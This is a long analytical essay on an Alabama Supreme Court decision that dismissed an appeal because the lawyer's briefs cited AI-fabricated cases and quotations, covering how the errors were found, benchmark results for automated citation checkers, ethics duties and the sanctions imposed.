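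The other misused cases are closer to Hall's subject. He described *Hensley v. Poole* (2005) as allowing a claim against a sibling who had used fiduciary power to enrich himself, much like the grandchildren's complaint about their uncle. The decision is actually about the fiduciary duties of majority and minority shareholders in a corporation. Hall then said that Illinois law was the same, citing the nonexistent version of *Mankowski*.

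The error about *Kennedy v. Western Sizzlin Corp.* (2003) is the hardest of these to catch. Hall wrote that the court had reversed a summary judgment after one side objected that it could not obtain evidence from the other. The court did reverse a summary judgment, but its decision does not mention the objection Hall cited it for.

*Hall v. Hall* (2004), whose parties happen to share the lawyer's surname, runs from page 78 to page 82, but Hall cited page 84 for one point and pages 83 and 84 for another. For the first point, he said the decision held summary judgment improper, but McCool found no sign of a summary judgment in the case's history. Hall cited the fifth case, *Ex parte Jackson* (2000), for a rule about which arguments parties may raise on appeal. In the real case, the court denied a request for an order to a lower court in a medical-malpractice suit.

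Hall's reply misstated comments on two legal texts. The first is the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many states have adopted with changes and whose drafters published comments explaining each section. Hall wrote that the comment on section 603 contains a warning to trustees who abuse a revocable trust for their own benefit, but no comment on that section supports this. The claim mattered because Bruce relied on section 603 of the Illinois trust code to argue that he had owed the grandchildren no duty. Hall also cited a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, a summary of trust law by the American Law Institute, as showing that courts refuse to shield fraud, but that comment defines who counts as a beneficiary.

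Hall cited the two journal articles, by Professors Alan Newman and John Dawson, near the end of the opening brief. According to Bruce's lawyers, the quoted words appear nowhere in either article. They added that Dawson's 1933 article discussed an Alabama statute and a rule about pausing legal deadlines that the state has since abandoned. Even an accurate quotation from it would have left Hall relying on outdated law.

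### Which errors a search would find

Searching a legal database by case name, the quickest check, would not have been enough here. It would have exposed *Domhoff*, and probably *Ruesing*, but for the other seven nonexistent cases in the reply it could have returned a real decision with the same or nearly the same name. Someone checking a long list might have accepted those seven as real.

Looking up the volume and page works better. It exposes all 14 nonexistent cases, because a different decision or none begins at the cited page, and it also exposes the wrong location for *Janowiak*. It doesn't help with the other 20 authorities, because their locations are correct except for the pinpoint page in *Hall v. Hall*.

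For the misquoted cases and articles, the next step is to search the text for the quoted words. A computer can do this, although a 1933 article may be hard to obtain. The search would have flagged *Abston* and *Kelly* in the same way, but only reading them shows that *Abston* supports the other side and *Kelly* supports Hall.

The remaining seven sources contain no quotation to search for, so somebody has to read them. Sometimes a glance is enough, as with the school-funding case. Its full heading, reproduced on Justia's *Ex Parte James* (2002), lists the governor as president of the State Board of Education, which should alert anyone looking for a case about trustees. *Kennedy* takes far longer, because a reader has to go through the whole decision to be sure that no party objected to a lack of evidence.

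### The apology in footnote 1

Before Hall wrote the reply, Bruce's lawyers had told him and the court about the six nonexistent cases, the seven misquoted ones and the two articles. In the reply, Hall addressed these errors only in a footnote on page 27, where he said that Laurie and Mark regretted having "misquoted two secondary sources," the articles by Newman and Dawson. Secondary sources are writings about the law, and courts give them less weight than decisions or statutes. Hall had admitted the least important errors and did not mention any of the 13 cases.

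Hall blamed the misquotations on his first use of an AI research tool, which he said he had used for commentary not readily available in standard legal databases. That may explain the articles, but it can't explain *Seabol* or *Abston*, since any legal database used in Alabama contains the decisions of the state's highest court. Hall accepted responsibility for not checking the original texts and promised that "the mistake will not recur."

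In the next sentence he argued that the principle behind the quotations was still "correct and well-settled": a fiduciary can't rely on a time limit if his own concealment caused the delay. He cited five authorities for it:

- *Ex parte Seabol* is real, but it is the case about the realtor and does not deal with concealment by a fiduciary.
- *Ex parte United Serv. Auto. Ass'n* does not exist.
- *Hughes v. Glover* does not exist.
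- *Franciscan Sisters Health Care Corp. v. Dean* is a real Illinois decision from 1983. Hall cited it twice more in the reply for much the same principle, and McCool found neither his quotation nor his description of the ruling in it.
- A section of the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary, completes the list. McCool did not comment on it.

So none of the four cases supports the principle that Hall called well-settled. He ended the footnote by criticizing Bruce's "extended focus on a citation error," which he took as a sign that Bruce had no serious answer on the law.

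The insurance case is the worst of the five, because Bruce's lawyers had already reported that they could find no trace of it. The reply still cites it four times, with an "s" missing from the name and an extra page in the pinpoint citation. The other five nonexistent cases the lawyers had identified are not among the reply's errors. McCool did not explain why this one remained.

Lowering the Bar's *The Mistake Will Not Recur [Until Two Sentences From Now]*, a post on a legal humor blog, observed that Hall had kept his promise for one sentence. Justice Greg Cook, who agreed with the main opinion but wrote separately, found it hard to imagine how this could have happened unless, "perhaps," Hall had been "using AI to craft the apology for having used AI." In the same passage, Cook gave Hall too much credit by saying that he had apologized for citing hallucinated cases. In the footnote, Hall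 apologized only for the articles. He first admitted that many of his authorities do not exist at the hearing in February 2026.

Cook's remark is a conjecture. The main opinion does not repeat it, and neither opinion reports that anyone asked Hall how he had written the footnote. The headline of Brauner's article changed Cook's "perhaps" to "apparently."

Another, simpler possibility is that Hall wrote the apology himself and copied the three citations from the body of his brief without looking them up. On page 17 of the reply, he cited *Seabol*, the insurance case and *Hughes* in the same order and with the same page numbers as in the footnote.

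## How false citations are found and what the checking costs

Bruce's lawyers checked the opening brief while writing their own. They reported the false authorities in three passages, spread over about a dozen pages that also contain their legal arguments. They wrote that the Nebraska case "does not appear to exist" and that they found "no record, opinion, or other indication" for three supposed Alabama decisions. The cautious wording makes sense, because a search can also fail because a database is incomplete or a lawyer mistyped a number.

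Justice Mendheim called opposing counsel the "first gatekeeper" against this kind of misconduct. That protection covered only the opening brief, so the court had to check the reply brief itself. McCool needed about 15 pages of the opinion to set out the results.

### Checking one citation

One of the most tangled citations in the reply is *Janowiak v. Tiesi*. On page 13, Hall quoted it as holding that claims for breach of fiduciary duty are "fundamentally different" from challenges to a will or similar document. He gave the location as 937 N.E.2d 1259, 1273-74. McCool reported what the court found but not the order in which it searched. A reader could get the same results in six steps:

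1. Look up the reporter citation. Page 1259 of volume 937 was the location of *State v. Laker*, an Indiana Court of Appeals decision. That court withdrew the opinion and replaced it with one in volume 939, and the bound copy of volume 937 omits the original.
2. Compare the name, court and year. The year, 2010, is right, but the parties and the state are wrong. The citation is therefore false, although the case may still exist.
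3. Search for the name alone. This turns up the real *Janowiak*, an Illinois appellate decision at 932 N.E.2d 569. A slip of the finger doesn't explain the difference, because the volume, the first page and the pinpoint pages are all wrong.
4. Open the pinpoint pages. Page 1273 belongs to a Massachusetts tax case, and an Ohio case about public records begins on page 1274. Hall's supposed Illinois passage would have to run from one into the other.
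5. Search for the quotation, first in the real case and then in the whole database, in case the lawyer confused two decisions. The court did not find Hall's words in *Janowiak*. On page 15 he attributed a second quotation to it, about turning legal deadlines into "tools for impunity," and the court could not find that in any other case either.
6. Read the case to see whether it supports the point anyway. Bruce's lawyers had already done this, because Hall had misquoted *Janowiak* in the opening brief too. They reported that it involves a trust but never discusses a trust's validity or a contest over one, so it can't support a rule about which claims count as contests.

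A single citation thus leads to decisions from four states. The court's correction also seems to contain a small error, giving the case's other location as "402 Ill. App. 997" without the "3d" that marks the third series of Illinois appellate reports. Such errors are common in legal writing and usually harmless, so a wrong number alone doesn't prove that somebody invented a case.

The sixth step may also need repeating each time a lawyer cites a real case for a new point, because a case that supports one point may not support another. Near the end of the reply, Hall cited *Ex parte Seabol* in an argument about waiver and preservation, the rules under which a party can lose an argument by not raising it in time. McCool noted that *Seabol* mentions neither subject.

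### What the checks cost

A language model writes a citation in seconds, but showing that the cited case does not exist takes longer. A reader can quickly confirm a real case by matching its name and location. An invented case has no match, so each failed search leaves another possibility to rule out. To check the nine nonexistent cases in the reply, McCool identified 18 real decisions, ten at the cited locations and eight with the same or nearly the same names. The location Hall gave for *Deroy v. Estate of Baron* alone led to four New York decisions that share a page.

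The only cost figure in the record is the $17,200 that Bruce's lawyers estimated. McCool gave no breakdown by hours or tasks. Spread evenly over the 15 faulty authorities listed for the opening brief, the estimate comes to about $1,150 each. That average is only a rough guide, since some authorities needed a single failed search while others, such as *Abston*, required a page of argument about what the case actually decided.

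The estimate leaves out the court's own time, which nobody priced. McCool wrote that Hall's conduct had "monopolized an inordinate amount" of the court's resources. Mendheim found that too strong, though he agreed that the court had spent more time than it usually does on an inadequate brief. Both thought that Bruce and his lawyers had suffered most. Mendheim added that the lawyers may have been unavailable to another client, and that the false citations had no doubt made a family lawsuit more stressful.

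The extra checking can continue after a case ends. McCool quoted the federal appeals court in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which had checked every citation by two lawyers who cited fake cases. The court wrote that it must now "independently verify everything" they write. Their future clients may therefore have to wait while judges check briefs that contain no errors.

A lawyer who files AI output without checking it saves his own time but takes up other people's. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the net benefit of AI is often negligible for lawyers who do check, because the more work they give it, the more output they have to verify by hand. This fits Hall's situation, since proper checking would have meant discarding most of his authorities and starting the research again.

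It is less convincing as a general rule. Finding a suitable case among millions can take much longer than confirming one that a program has suggested, especially if the program links to the text. McCool himself wrote that AI-assisted research can be quite helpful. Yuvaraj reasons from lawyers' duties and the flaws of AI systems, but how much time AI saves after checking has to be measured. That probably depends on how many of the suggestions are sound.

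The total burden may grow even if models improve. Liu and colleagues tested eight ChatGPT models and found that the error rate rose again and that newer models put more citations into each document. If a model's error rate halves while the number of citations doubles, readers face the same number of false citations but have twice as many citations to check. Cheaper drafting may also lead to more filings. Liu and colleagues cite a forthcoming article by Chang that compares this to the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently can increase the total amount burned.

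### How automatic checkers work

A simple checker finds every string in a brief that resembles a citation and looks it up in a database. The free database CourtListener offers such a lookup. This automates the first two steps of the procedure, but it can't distinguish a case that doesn't exist from one that the database lacks. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 different citations from federal appellate briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%, mostly because they used the private numbering of Westlaw or Lexis. Anyone who treated every failed lookup as a fabrication would have wrongly accused many lawyers.

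More elaborate checkers are agents, in which a language model chooses each search after seeing the result of the last. The agent Liu and colleagues tested first lists the citations, quotations and claimed holdings in a passage. It can then look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web by keyword, open an opinion, and search or read its text. After each action it updates a written record that marks every item as correct, hallucinated or pending. It can take at most 30 actions. The agent works much as a careful person would, including looking elsewhere for a missing case before giving up on it.

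### What the checkers miss

To measure how well such systems work, Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite. It contains 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, a period chosen to exclude AI-written text. They planted errors in half of the excerpts. They also added 300 descriptions of holdings that language models had written for the earlier study by Dahl and colleagues. A check against Westlaw found that only 42 of the 300 were right. In total, 1,107 of the test's 4,499 citations contain an error.

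The researchers used 390 of the 1,300 entries to compare six systems. Five were language models running in the agent just described, and the sixth was Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the model Opus 4.8. The main measures are recall, the share of the errors that a system finds, and precision, the share of its warnings that are justified. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a system must do well on both to score highly.

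GPT-5 found the largest share of the errors (84.4%), but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its warnings were correct, which gave it the higher F1 score (68.8% against 55.0%). Without the agent's search tools, GPT-5 found only 58.2% of the errors.

Search tools did not help every model overall. They raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall from 43.5% to 66.9% but lowered its precision from 25.3% to 16.9%, so about five in six of its warnings were wrong. The share of false alarms would be even higher for a brief written honestly, because it would contain fewer real errors.

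The kind of error makes a large difference. This table gives the recall of the two best systems and of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model:

| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation that matches no case | 100% | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| Name and location from different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 49.1% |
| Wrong pinpoint page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
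| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 45.8% |

The fake citations in the first row are easier to catch than those in real filings. Liu and colleagues invented whole series of books for them, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183," whereas Hall's nonexistent cases all had locations in real series. Most of the invented cases in his reply resemble the second row, since they combine the name of one real case with the location of another. GPT-5 caught every planted error of that kind, so a similar tool would probably have flagged most of Hall's invented cases before he filed.

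Hall's false quotations should also have been easier to catch than those in the test, which differed from real quotations by only one or two words. His were often whole sentences with no counterpart in the opinion. The test gives less reason to expect that a checker would catch the sources he misdescribed. Even GPT-5 missed about one in six misstated holdings, and the test covers only court decisions, so it doesn't measure how a checker would handle the journal articles or trust code comments he cited.

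Pinpoint pages are hard partly because free databases often lack the page numbers of the printed volumes, which come from commercial publishers. Even a better model can't find page numbers that are missing from its sources. Of all the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no page numbers or no usable text.

Gaps in the free databases also cause false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not match. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 by other routes, such as finding another opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided. Canada, by contrast, has a free nonprofit database, CanLII, with judgments from all the country's courts. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian ruling that described this kind of check as "a simple search on CanLII."

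Length is also a problem. The median excerpt in the test had only two citations, yet GPT-5 used up its 30 actions on 29.5% of the excerpts, often by repeating a search that had already failed. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. Developers have since released stronger models than those tested, which may well score higher, but the missing page numbers would still limit them.

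False alarms add little work for a lawyer before filing, since he ought to look up the cases anyway. They matter much more if an opponent or a judge relies on the tool to accuse someone. A warning is then at most a reason to look up the case. Even a correct warning doesn't prove that AI was involved, because GPT-5 also found more than ten mistakes that humans had made in the original briefs, including a case cited to volume 587 instead of 567.

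### Whether opposing counsel must look

Bruce's lawyers had an interest in exposing Hall's errors, but they objected to the work. They argued that Bruce could not respond to cases that don't exist and "should not be required to do so." Virginia's bar has taken up the separate question of whether a lawyer has a professional duty to look for such errors.

The Virginia State Bar's proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902 addresses whether diligence and competence require lawyers to identify misstatements of law or fact in an opponent's filing and tell the court. It also discusses when lawyers with reliable information that a filing contains AI-invented misstatements must report the opponent for discipline. The bar's May 27 announcement, *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* (2026), lists these questions but not the committee's answers. The comment period ended on July 10, and in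 early December 2026 the opinion still appeared to be a proposal.

The Virginia State Bar's previous opinion on AI, number 1901, concerns lawyers' fees for AI-assisted work. After public comment, the bar's council voted 62 to 1 to ask the Supreme Court of Virginia to adopt it (Virginia State Bar, 2025). The bar filed its petition on July 24, 2025, and the court approved the opinion on November 24 (Supreme Court of Virginia, 2025).

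Virginia's existing rules depend on what a lawyer already knows. *Va. R. Sup. Ct. 3.3* requires a lawyer who receives information "clearly establishing" that someone other than a client has committed a fraud on a court to reveal the fraud promptly. The rule may not cover a careless citation, since fraud ordinarily involves an intent to deceive, and Hall maintained that he had none.

The duty to report another lawyer to the bar also depends on knowledge. Spahn, a lawyer who summarizes Virginia's ethics opinions, describes one that requires "a substantial degree of certainty" rather than rumor or suspicion. Another opinion, summarized in Spahn (2000), says only that lawyers "may" have to report an opponent whose court filing contains allegations known to be false. Neither summary mentions a duty to investigate. *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, from the UIC Law Library in Chicago,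 says lawyers must report substantial misconduct they know about but have no affirmative duty to investigate.

There is a good case for requiring opposing lawyers to do at least the first two steps of the check. They have to read the brief anyway, usually know the subject better than the judge, and would find it hard to write a competent answer without opening the main cases. But their client pays for the work, at least until a court orders the other side to reimburse the client. A rule could also expose lawyers to discipline for overlooking someone else's fabrication.

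A duty covering every misstatement of law would be much harder to apply, because lawyers routinely argue about what a real case means, and the line between a strained reading and a false one is often unclear. Such a duty would also cover misdescribed holdings, which take the most reading to detect. A duty to tell the court would be awkward to carry out for reply briefs like Hall's, which the other side normally can't answer.

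## Why the court dismissed the appeal, and what that meant for the clients

After checking both briefs, the justices issued a show-cause order on January 26, 2026, that dealt with Hall's conduct. McCool mentions no separate warning to Laurie and Mark that they might lose the appeal.

When Hall asked to withdraw on February 2, he told the court that Vaughan Drinkard, the grandchildren's trial lawyer, would continue to represent them. Drinkard had not signed either appeal brief.

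Hall brought his own lawyer to the February 4 hearing. He admitted the misuse of AI, apologized, took sole responsibility, and conceded that penalties were appropriate. He also said he had reported himself to the Alabama State Bar, and he offered to reimburse Bruce.

Hall had reason to seek leniency, and these admissions may have helped him. They did little for his clients, Laurie and Mark, who needed the court to consider their appeal despite the briefs. McCool does not report that anyone spoke for them at the hearing.

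### The request for new briefs

Two days after the hearing, Drinkard asked the court to let each side file a supplemental brief. This was the grandchildren's best chance to argue their case with real authorities. The court refused on April 24, in the same decision that dismissed the appeal and let Hall withdraw. McCool added that the court would probably have disqualified Hall if he had not asked to withdraw.

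In refusing, McCool wrote that Alabama's appellate rules do not provide for a new brief, with new arguments and authorities, from a party whose lawyer filed a poor one. He called it "a second bite at the apple" that would be unfair to Bruce and inefficient for the courts.

New briefs would have required Bruce's lawyers to answer a second set of arguments, and Bruce would have waited longer to learn whether he could keep his judgment. Hall could also have fixed the problem earlier by withdrawing the false authorities or asking to correct the opening brief once Bruce's brief identified them. Instead, he filed a reply that cited more false authorities.

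On the other hand, Drinkard's proposal would have allowed Bruce a second brief too, and the court could have tried to make Hall pay for it, though money would not have made up for the delay. Rule 1 of the appellate rules, as published by the Alabama Judicial System, supports both sides. Under it, courts must read the rules to secure the "just, speedy, and inexpensive" determination of every appellate proceeding "on its merits." New briefs would have helped the court reach the merits but made the appeal slower and more expensive.

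The rules don't mention second briefs, but the court could probably have allowed one anyway, since the title of Rule 2 refers to "suspension of rules" as well as penalties. Its refusal is easier to defend as a choice in favor of Bruce than as something the rules required.

### From a bad brief to a dismissed appeal

The court began with Rule 28(a)(10), which requires an appellant to support each argument with citations to legal authorities and to the relevant parts of the record. Alabama courts may disregard an argument that lacks this support, and McCool quoted *Jimmy Day Plumbing & Heating, Inc. v. Smith* (2007) on that point. Bruce's lawyers had cited *White Sands Group v. PRS II* (2008), which treats such arguments as waived, meaning the party has lost the right to make them.

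McCool then treated a false authority as no authority at all, and concluded that the court had "nothing to review."

That is slightly overstated, because *Kelly* and *Liberty National* did support Hall's point about juries, even though he misquoted them. But those two cases were not enough to support the appeal, because the grandchildren also needed authority on Bruce's disputed duty to disclose the amendments, and the court would have had to find it for them.

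Justice Cook pointed out that a court normally affirms the judgment when an appellant's argument is unsupported. The appellant has given the court no valid reason to change the judgment, so it stands. The majority needed a further reason to dismiss the appeal instead.

The court relied partly on Rule 38, which lets an appellate court award damages and costs when an appeal is frivolous. McCool defined "frivolous" as "[l]acking a legal basis or legal merit," quoting *Black's Law Dictionary*. He wrote that an appeal can be frivolous because of its purpose, such as delay or harassment, or because of the way the appellant presents it. Hall's citations made this appeal frivolous in the second way.

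The grandchildren's question about the deadline for suing was not frivolous. But under McCool's reasoning, a client's appeal can raise a reasonable legal question and still be frivolous if the lawyer supports it with invented cases.

His example of frivolous presentation is *Johnson v. Ives*, a 2016 decision of the Alabama Court of Civil Appeals. The appellant's brief completely failed to comply with Rule 28, but it also raised an issue "clearly contrary to well-settled, black-letter law." Because the appeal was weak in substance too, *Ives* only partly supports calling an appeal frivolous for its presentation alone.

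The power to dismiss comes from Rule 2. According to the Alabama Judicial System's *Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, Rule 2*, a court must dismiss an appeal if the appellant files the notice of appeal too late. It may dismiss one for any of four other reasons:

- The appellant misses the deadline for a brief.
- The appeal is frivolous under Rule 38.
- The appellant has obviously failed to pursue the appeal.
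- A party has failed to comply substantially with the rules.

McCool relied on the second and fourth. Justice Mendheim, who also supported dismissal, cited only the second. Either was enough to dismiss the appeal, but both also allowed the court to choose a milder response.

McCool explained in footnote 5 that the dismissal was a sanction for "particularly egregious facts" and that courts must judge each case on its own facts. Citing one invented case in an Alabama appeal therefore doesn't automatically lead to dismissal, and an opponent can't demand it.

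McCool did not identify in the footnote which facts made this case egregious enough for dismissal. The number of false authorities clearly mattered to him, as did the time Bruce and the court had lost. But he set no threshold and did not say whether a prompt correction after Bruce's brief would have saved the appeal. Litigants in similar cases already before the court will soon need to know. Oregon's highest court dismissed a petition on similar grounds in June, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

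### The votes

Eight of the nine justices supported dismissal, and seven of them agreed with the main opinion in full. Justices Shaw, Wise, Bryan and Parker joined it without writing separately. Cook joined it and added his own reasons. McCool also wrote a concurrence, which Chief Justice Stewart joined.

Justice Mendheim cast the eighth vote for dismissal but dissented from parts of the penalty against Hall. Only Justice Sellers opposed dismissal, and he would have affirmed the circuit court's judgment instead. No justice voted to revive the lawsuit or wrote in favor of Drinkard's request for new briefs.

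### Whether clients should pay for their lawyer's conduct

Nobody has suggested that Laurie or Mark knew about the false citations. McCool recognized that such citations can deprive a client of "arguments based on authentic judicial precedents," quoting a 2023 federal decision, *Mata v. Avianca*. But he did not discuss whether it was fair to dismiss the grandchildren's appeal because of what Hall had done.

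Sellers would not have dismissed Laurie and Mark's appeal as a sanction for the citing of nonexistent cases. He relied on the law of agency, under which a client is the principal and a lawyer is the agent, who acts on the client's behalf within limits the client sets. Acts outside those limits do not bind the client, and Sellers could not imagine that Laurie and Mark had "authorized, encouraged, or consented to" the false citations.

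The trouble with this argument is that clients rarely authorize a lawyer's mistakes. They authorize the lawyer to write and file a brief, and are usually bound by the result. Clients don't authorize a lawyer to miss an appeal deadline either, yet Rule 2 requires dismissal when that happens. If a lack of specific consent were enough to spare a client, few procedural penalties could affect clients at all.

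Sellers had also joined a decision that took a much stricter view. In September 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld a default judgment, a loss without a trial, against two companies whose representative had repeatedly failed to appear for questioning under oath. According to FindLaw's copy of *Mobile Investments, LLC, and The Broadway Group, LLC v. Corporate Pharmacy Services*, the companies blamed their former lawyer, who they said had not told them about the court's orders. In an opinion by Cook, the Supreme Court answered that a lawyer's acts in legal proceedings bind the client unless there is fraud or collusion. The court also treats the client as knowing whatever the lawyer knows.

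The fraud exception might have helped Sellers more than his argument about authority, but he would have had to show that Hall acted dishonestly. The court made no such finding, and Hall said he had not intended to mislead anyone.

*Mobile Investments* is an imperfect answer to Sellers because the clients in that case were themselves at fault. Their representative knew the date of every appointment and canceled each time. The trial judge had also tried milder measures first. He issued several orders, then imposed a financial penalty, then gave a written warning that a default judgment would probably follow, and that warning went to the companies' own office. Cook called the judge's efforts "a model to follow." The record contains no comparable warning to Laurie and Mark.

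The Alabama Supreme Court has been more forgiving when only the lawyer was at fault. In August 2025, it revived Bonnie Myers's lawsuit against a hospital, which a trial court had dismissed over a missed conference. Her lawyer had overlooked the email announcing the date. McCool wrote the lead opinion for four justices, Maynard Nexsen reported.

The court did much the same thing three weeks after *Ibach*. A trial court had dismissed two couples' counterclaims against a builder because nobody appeared for them at a hearing. Their lawyer had called the same day to explain that it was a calendar mistake. According to FindLaw's copy of *Kenneth Laddie, Rebekah Laddie, Phillip Dial, and Rhonda Dial v. Alaran Construction*, the justices reversed, calling dismissal with prejudice, which bars a party from bringing the claim again, a "harsh sanction" for "extreme circumstances." Of the five justices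 who decided *Laddie*, all but Sellers had just voted to dismiss the grandchildren's appeal.

These decisions can be reconciled with *Ibach*. They apply a rule for trial courts, where a dismissal can end a claim before any judge has ruled on its merits or on a defense to it. Laurie and Mark had already received a hearing and a judgment in the circuit court. Missing a hearing is also a single mistake with a simple explanation, while Hall's two briefs contained dozens of errors.

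They also expose a weakness in McCool's reasoning. *Laddie* requires a clear record of delay, willful default or defiance. A default is willful if the failure to act was conscious or intentional, even without a bad motive, but not if it was accidental. McCool wrote that the result was the same whether Hall had acted "intentionally, recklessly, or negligently," because the opponent and the court lost the time either way. They did, but that doesn't explain why a client should lose an appeal. In the calendar cases, the clients kept their claims precisely because the lawyer's failure was accidental.

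Cook accepted dismissal for a better reason. Hall had learned of the problem, apologized and then cited more nonexistent cases. Cook had first been inclined to affirm, and he thought courts should generally punish the lawyer rather than the client in these cases. He wrote that dismissal should be "one of the last tools used, not the first tool." In most future cases, he would prefer some or all of the other penalties the court imposed on Hall.

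Repetition after a warning brings the case closer to the standard in *Laddie*. The opening brief could have been plain carelessness, but Bruce's lawyers had warned Hall by the time he filed the reply, and he still cited one of the cases they could not find. Cook's reason explains why Hall deserved a stronger response than an ordinary affirmance, but the grandchildren had not ignored any warning themselves.

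The majority's best argument is fairness to Bruce. He was no more responsible for the briefs than Laurie and Mark were, but they had chosen Hall and might be able to recover their losses from him. Bruce had won his case and then had to defend the judgment against cases that did not exist. If one side had to bear the consequences of Hall's conduct, there is a good case that it should be the side he represented. That argument supports ending the appeal without new briefs, but it doesn't support choosing dismissal over affirmance, which would have protected Bruce just as well.

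### What an affirmance would have changed

Dismissing the appeal instead of affirming the judgment made almost no difference to the family lawsuit. Either would have left in place the circuit court's judgment that every claim against Bruce was too late, and Hall bore the financial penalties regardless. The court's refusal to allow new briefs mattered much more to Laurie and Mark, because new briefs were their only realistic way to change the outcome.

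The two justices who discussed affirmance also meant different things by it. Cook meant the court's usual response to a brief without valid authority, which is to treat the arguments as waived and leave the judgment in place. The grandchildren would not have received a ruling on their arguments that way either, so it's not obvious why Cook considered dismissal so much harsher in this case, except as a statement of how seriously the court took the misconduct.

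Sellers wanted to affirm on the merits. He wrote that trust and estate law, as applied in the case, "shows no error on the part of the trial court." An affirmance would at least have told the grandchildren that a higher court had considered their case and rejected it. It could also have guided lower courts on which deadline applies when relatives challenge changes to a revocable trust, a question the dismissal does not address.

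But Sellers stated his conclusion in one sentence without explaining it. He did not address the fact that the two-year period for contesting Betty's trust had not run out when the grandchildren sued. The grandchildren had argued that this limit did not govern their claims, so they may have given up any benefit from it. A merits ruling would have been more useful if it had dealt with that question.

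### What the clients could still do

The first option was to ask the justices to reconsider. The Alabama Judicial System's *Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure, Rule 40* gives a losing party 14 days to apply for a rehearing, so the deadline in this case was May 8, 2026. The application must identify points of law or fact that the court overlooked or misunderstood, and it must come with a supporting brief. Drinkard could have used it to point out that the clients were not involved, or to raise the earlier decisions that spared clients the consequences of their lawyers' mistakes.

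A party can apply as of right only if it originally filed a brief "as provided by the rules," and the court had just held that the grandchildren's briefs broke those rules. Even so, this requirement probably would not have barred them, because the drafting committee's comments describe it as a bar on parties who filed no original brief and say that in civil cases it would ordinarily affect only appellees.

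There is no public sign that Laurie and Mark applied. Hall Approved, a free archive of American case law, lists the court's 2026 opinions through June 26 and has nothing under their case number after April 24. An application that the court denied without an opinion might not appear there.

The other possibility is a malpractice claim against Hall. Under Alabama's Legal Services Liability Act, a client generally has two years from the lawyer's act or omission to sue, with a limited extension if the client could not have discovered the problem in time. Because Hall filed his briefs in 2025, the two-year period could run out in 2027.

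Hall's admissions would make it fairly easy to show that his work fell below the required standard. Mendheim wrote that Hall's representation on appeal "was of no benefit" to the grandchildren and that they would apparently have done better representing themselves. Proving that Hall's conduct caused them a loss would be much harder. A client who blames a lawyer for losing an appeal ordinarily has to show that a competent lawyer would have won it. Laurie and Mark would also have to show that winning the appeal would have led to a recovery from Bruce, which means arguing much of the original lawsuit again with Hall as the defendant.

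Hall could borrow many of Bruce's arguments. Bruce had argued that the grandchildren knew enough to sue in 2017, that they never brought a fraud claim, and that they had failed to raise one of their appeal arguments properly in the trial court. He also argued that Alabama does not recognize a claim for interference with an expected inheritance. Hall could also cite Justice Sellers, who had reviewed the record and found no error.

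Because the majority dismissed the appeal without deciding the merits, Laurie and Mark can still argue that they would have won with proper briefs. Sellers wanted to affirm on the merits instead, to spare the clients a penalty for their lawyer's conduct. But Hall could then have answered that the state's highest court had already found no error in the judgment, and the clients could have lost their best chance of compensation.

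## The penalties on the lawyer and the limits of the court's power

Besides dismissing the appeal, the court imposed four penalties, all on Hall alone:

1. He must pay Bruce $17,200 in attorney fees and costs, less anything he has already paid.
2. He must pay double the costs of the appeal that are payable to the court.
3. He may not file anything else in the Alabama Supreme Court unless another lawyer in good standing also signs it.
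4. The court referred him to the Alabama State Bar for possible discipline.

McCool relied on Rule 38 and the court's inherent authority. Rule 38, which covers frivolous civil appeals, lets an appellate court award "just damages and single or double costs to the appellee." The court can do this on its own initiative, and McCool mentions no request from Bruce for penalties. Inherent authority is the court's power to manage its own proceedings without a specific rule or statute. For this he cited *Ex parte Segrest*, a 1998 Alabama decision that describes a "power to conduct judicial proceedings in an efficient and effective manner."

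He did not say which power supports which penalty. Rule 38 covers only money, so the signature requirement must come from the court's inherent authority. The basis for the double costs is much less clear.

### The payment to Bruce

The $17,200 fits Rule 38 most easily because it compensates the appellee for what the false authorities cost him. Hall had already paid that amount in February, so the court's April order cost him nothing more, but it made his voluntary payment a legal obligation.

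A week after the decision, the bar's general counsel, Roman Shaul, told its governing board about a "$17,000 fine," according to the Alabama State Bar's *Board of Bar Commission Minutes* (2026). The term "fine" is misleading, because a fine punishes the offender and normally goes to the government, while Hall's money went to Bruce's side as compensation.

McCool cited two earlier awards for frivolous appeals, $7,070.54 in *Powers v. Chandler Homes* and $3,495 in *Guthrie v. Fanning*. Hall's payment is almost two and a half times the first and almost five times the second. The amounts are a poor measure of how badly each lawyer or party behaved, because these awards depend mainly on how much work the other side had to do. The *Guthrie* award was also based partly on the Alabama Litigation Accountability Act, which McCool did not use against Hall.

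The three amounts may not cover the same things either. The $17,200 was for responding to the false authorities, not for the whole appeal. McCool described the *Powers* award as "just damages" and the *Guthrie* award as attorney fees, but he did not say how much of the work on those appeals either award covered. The $17,200 was an estimate, while $7,070.54 is exact enough that it looks like a billed amount. The court had little reason to examine the estimate closely after Hall had paid it in full.

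McCool's citation to *Powers* also seems to contain a small error. He dated the decision to 2012 but placed it in volume 413 of the *Southern Reporter*, third series. *Guthrie*, from 2020, is in volume 329, so *Powers* must be more recent.

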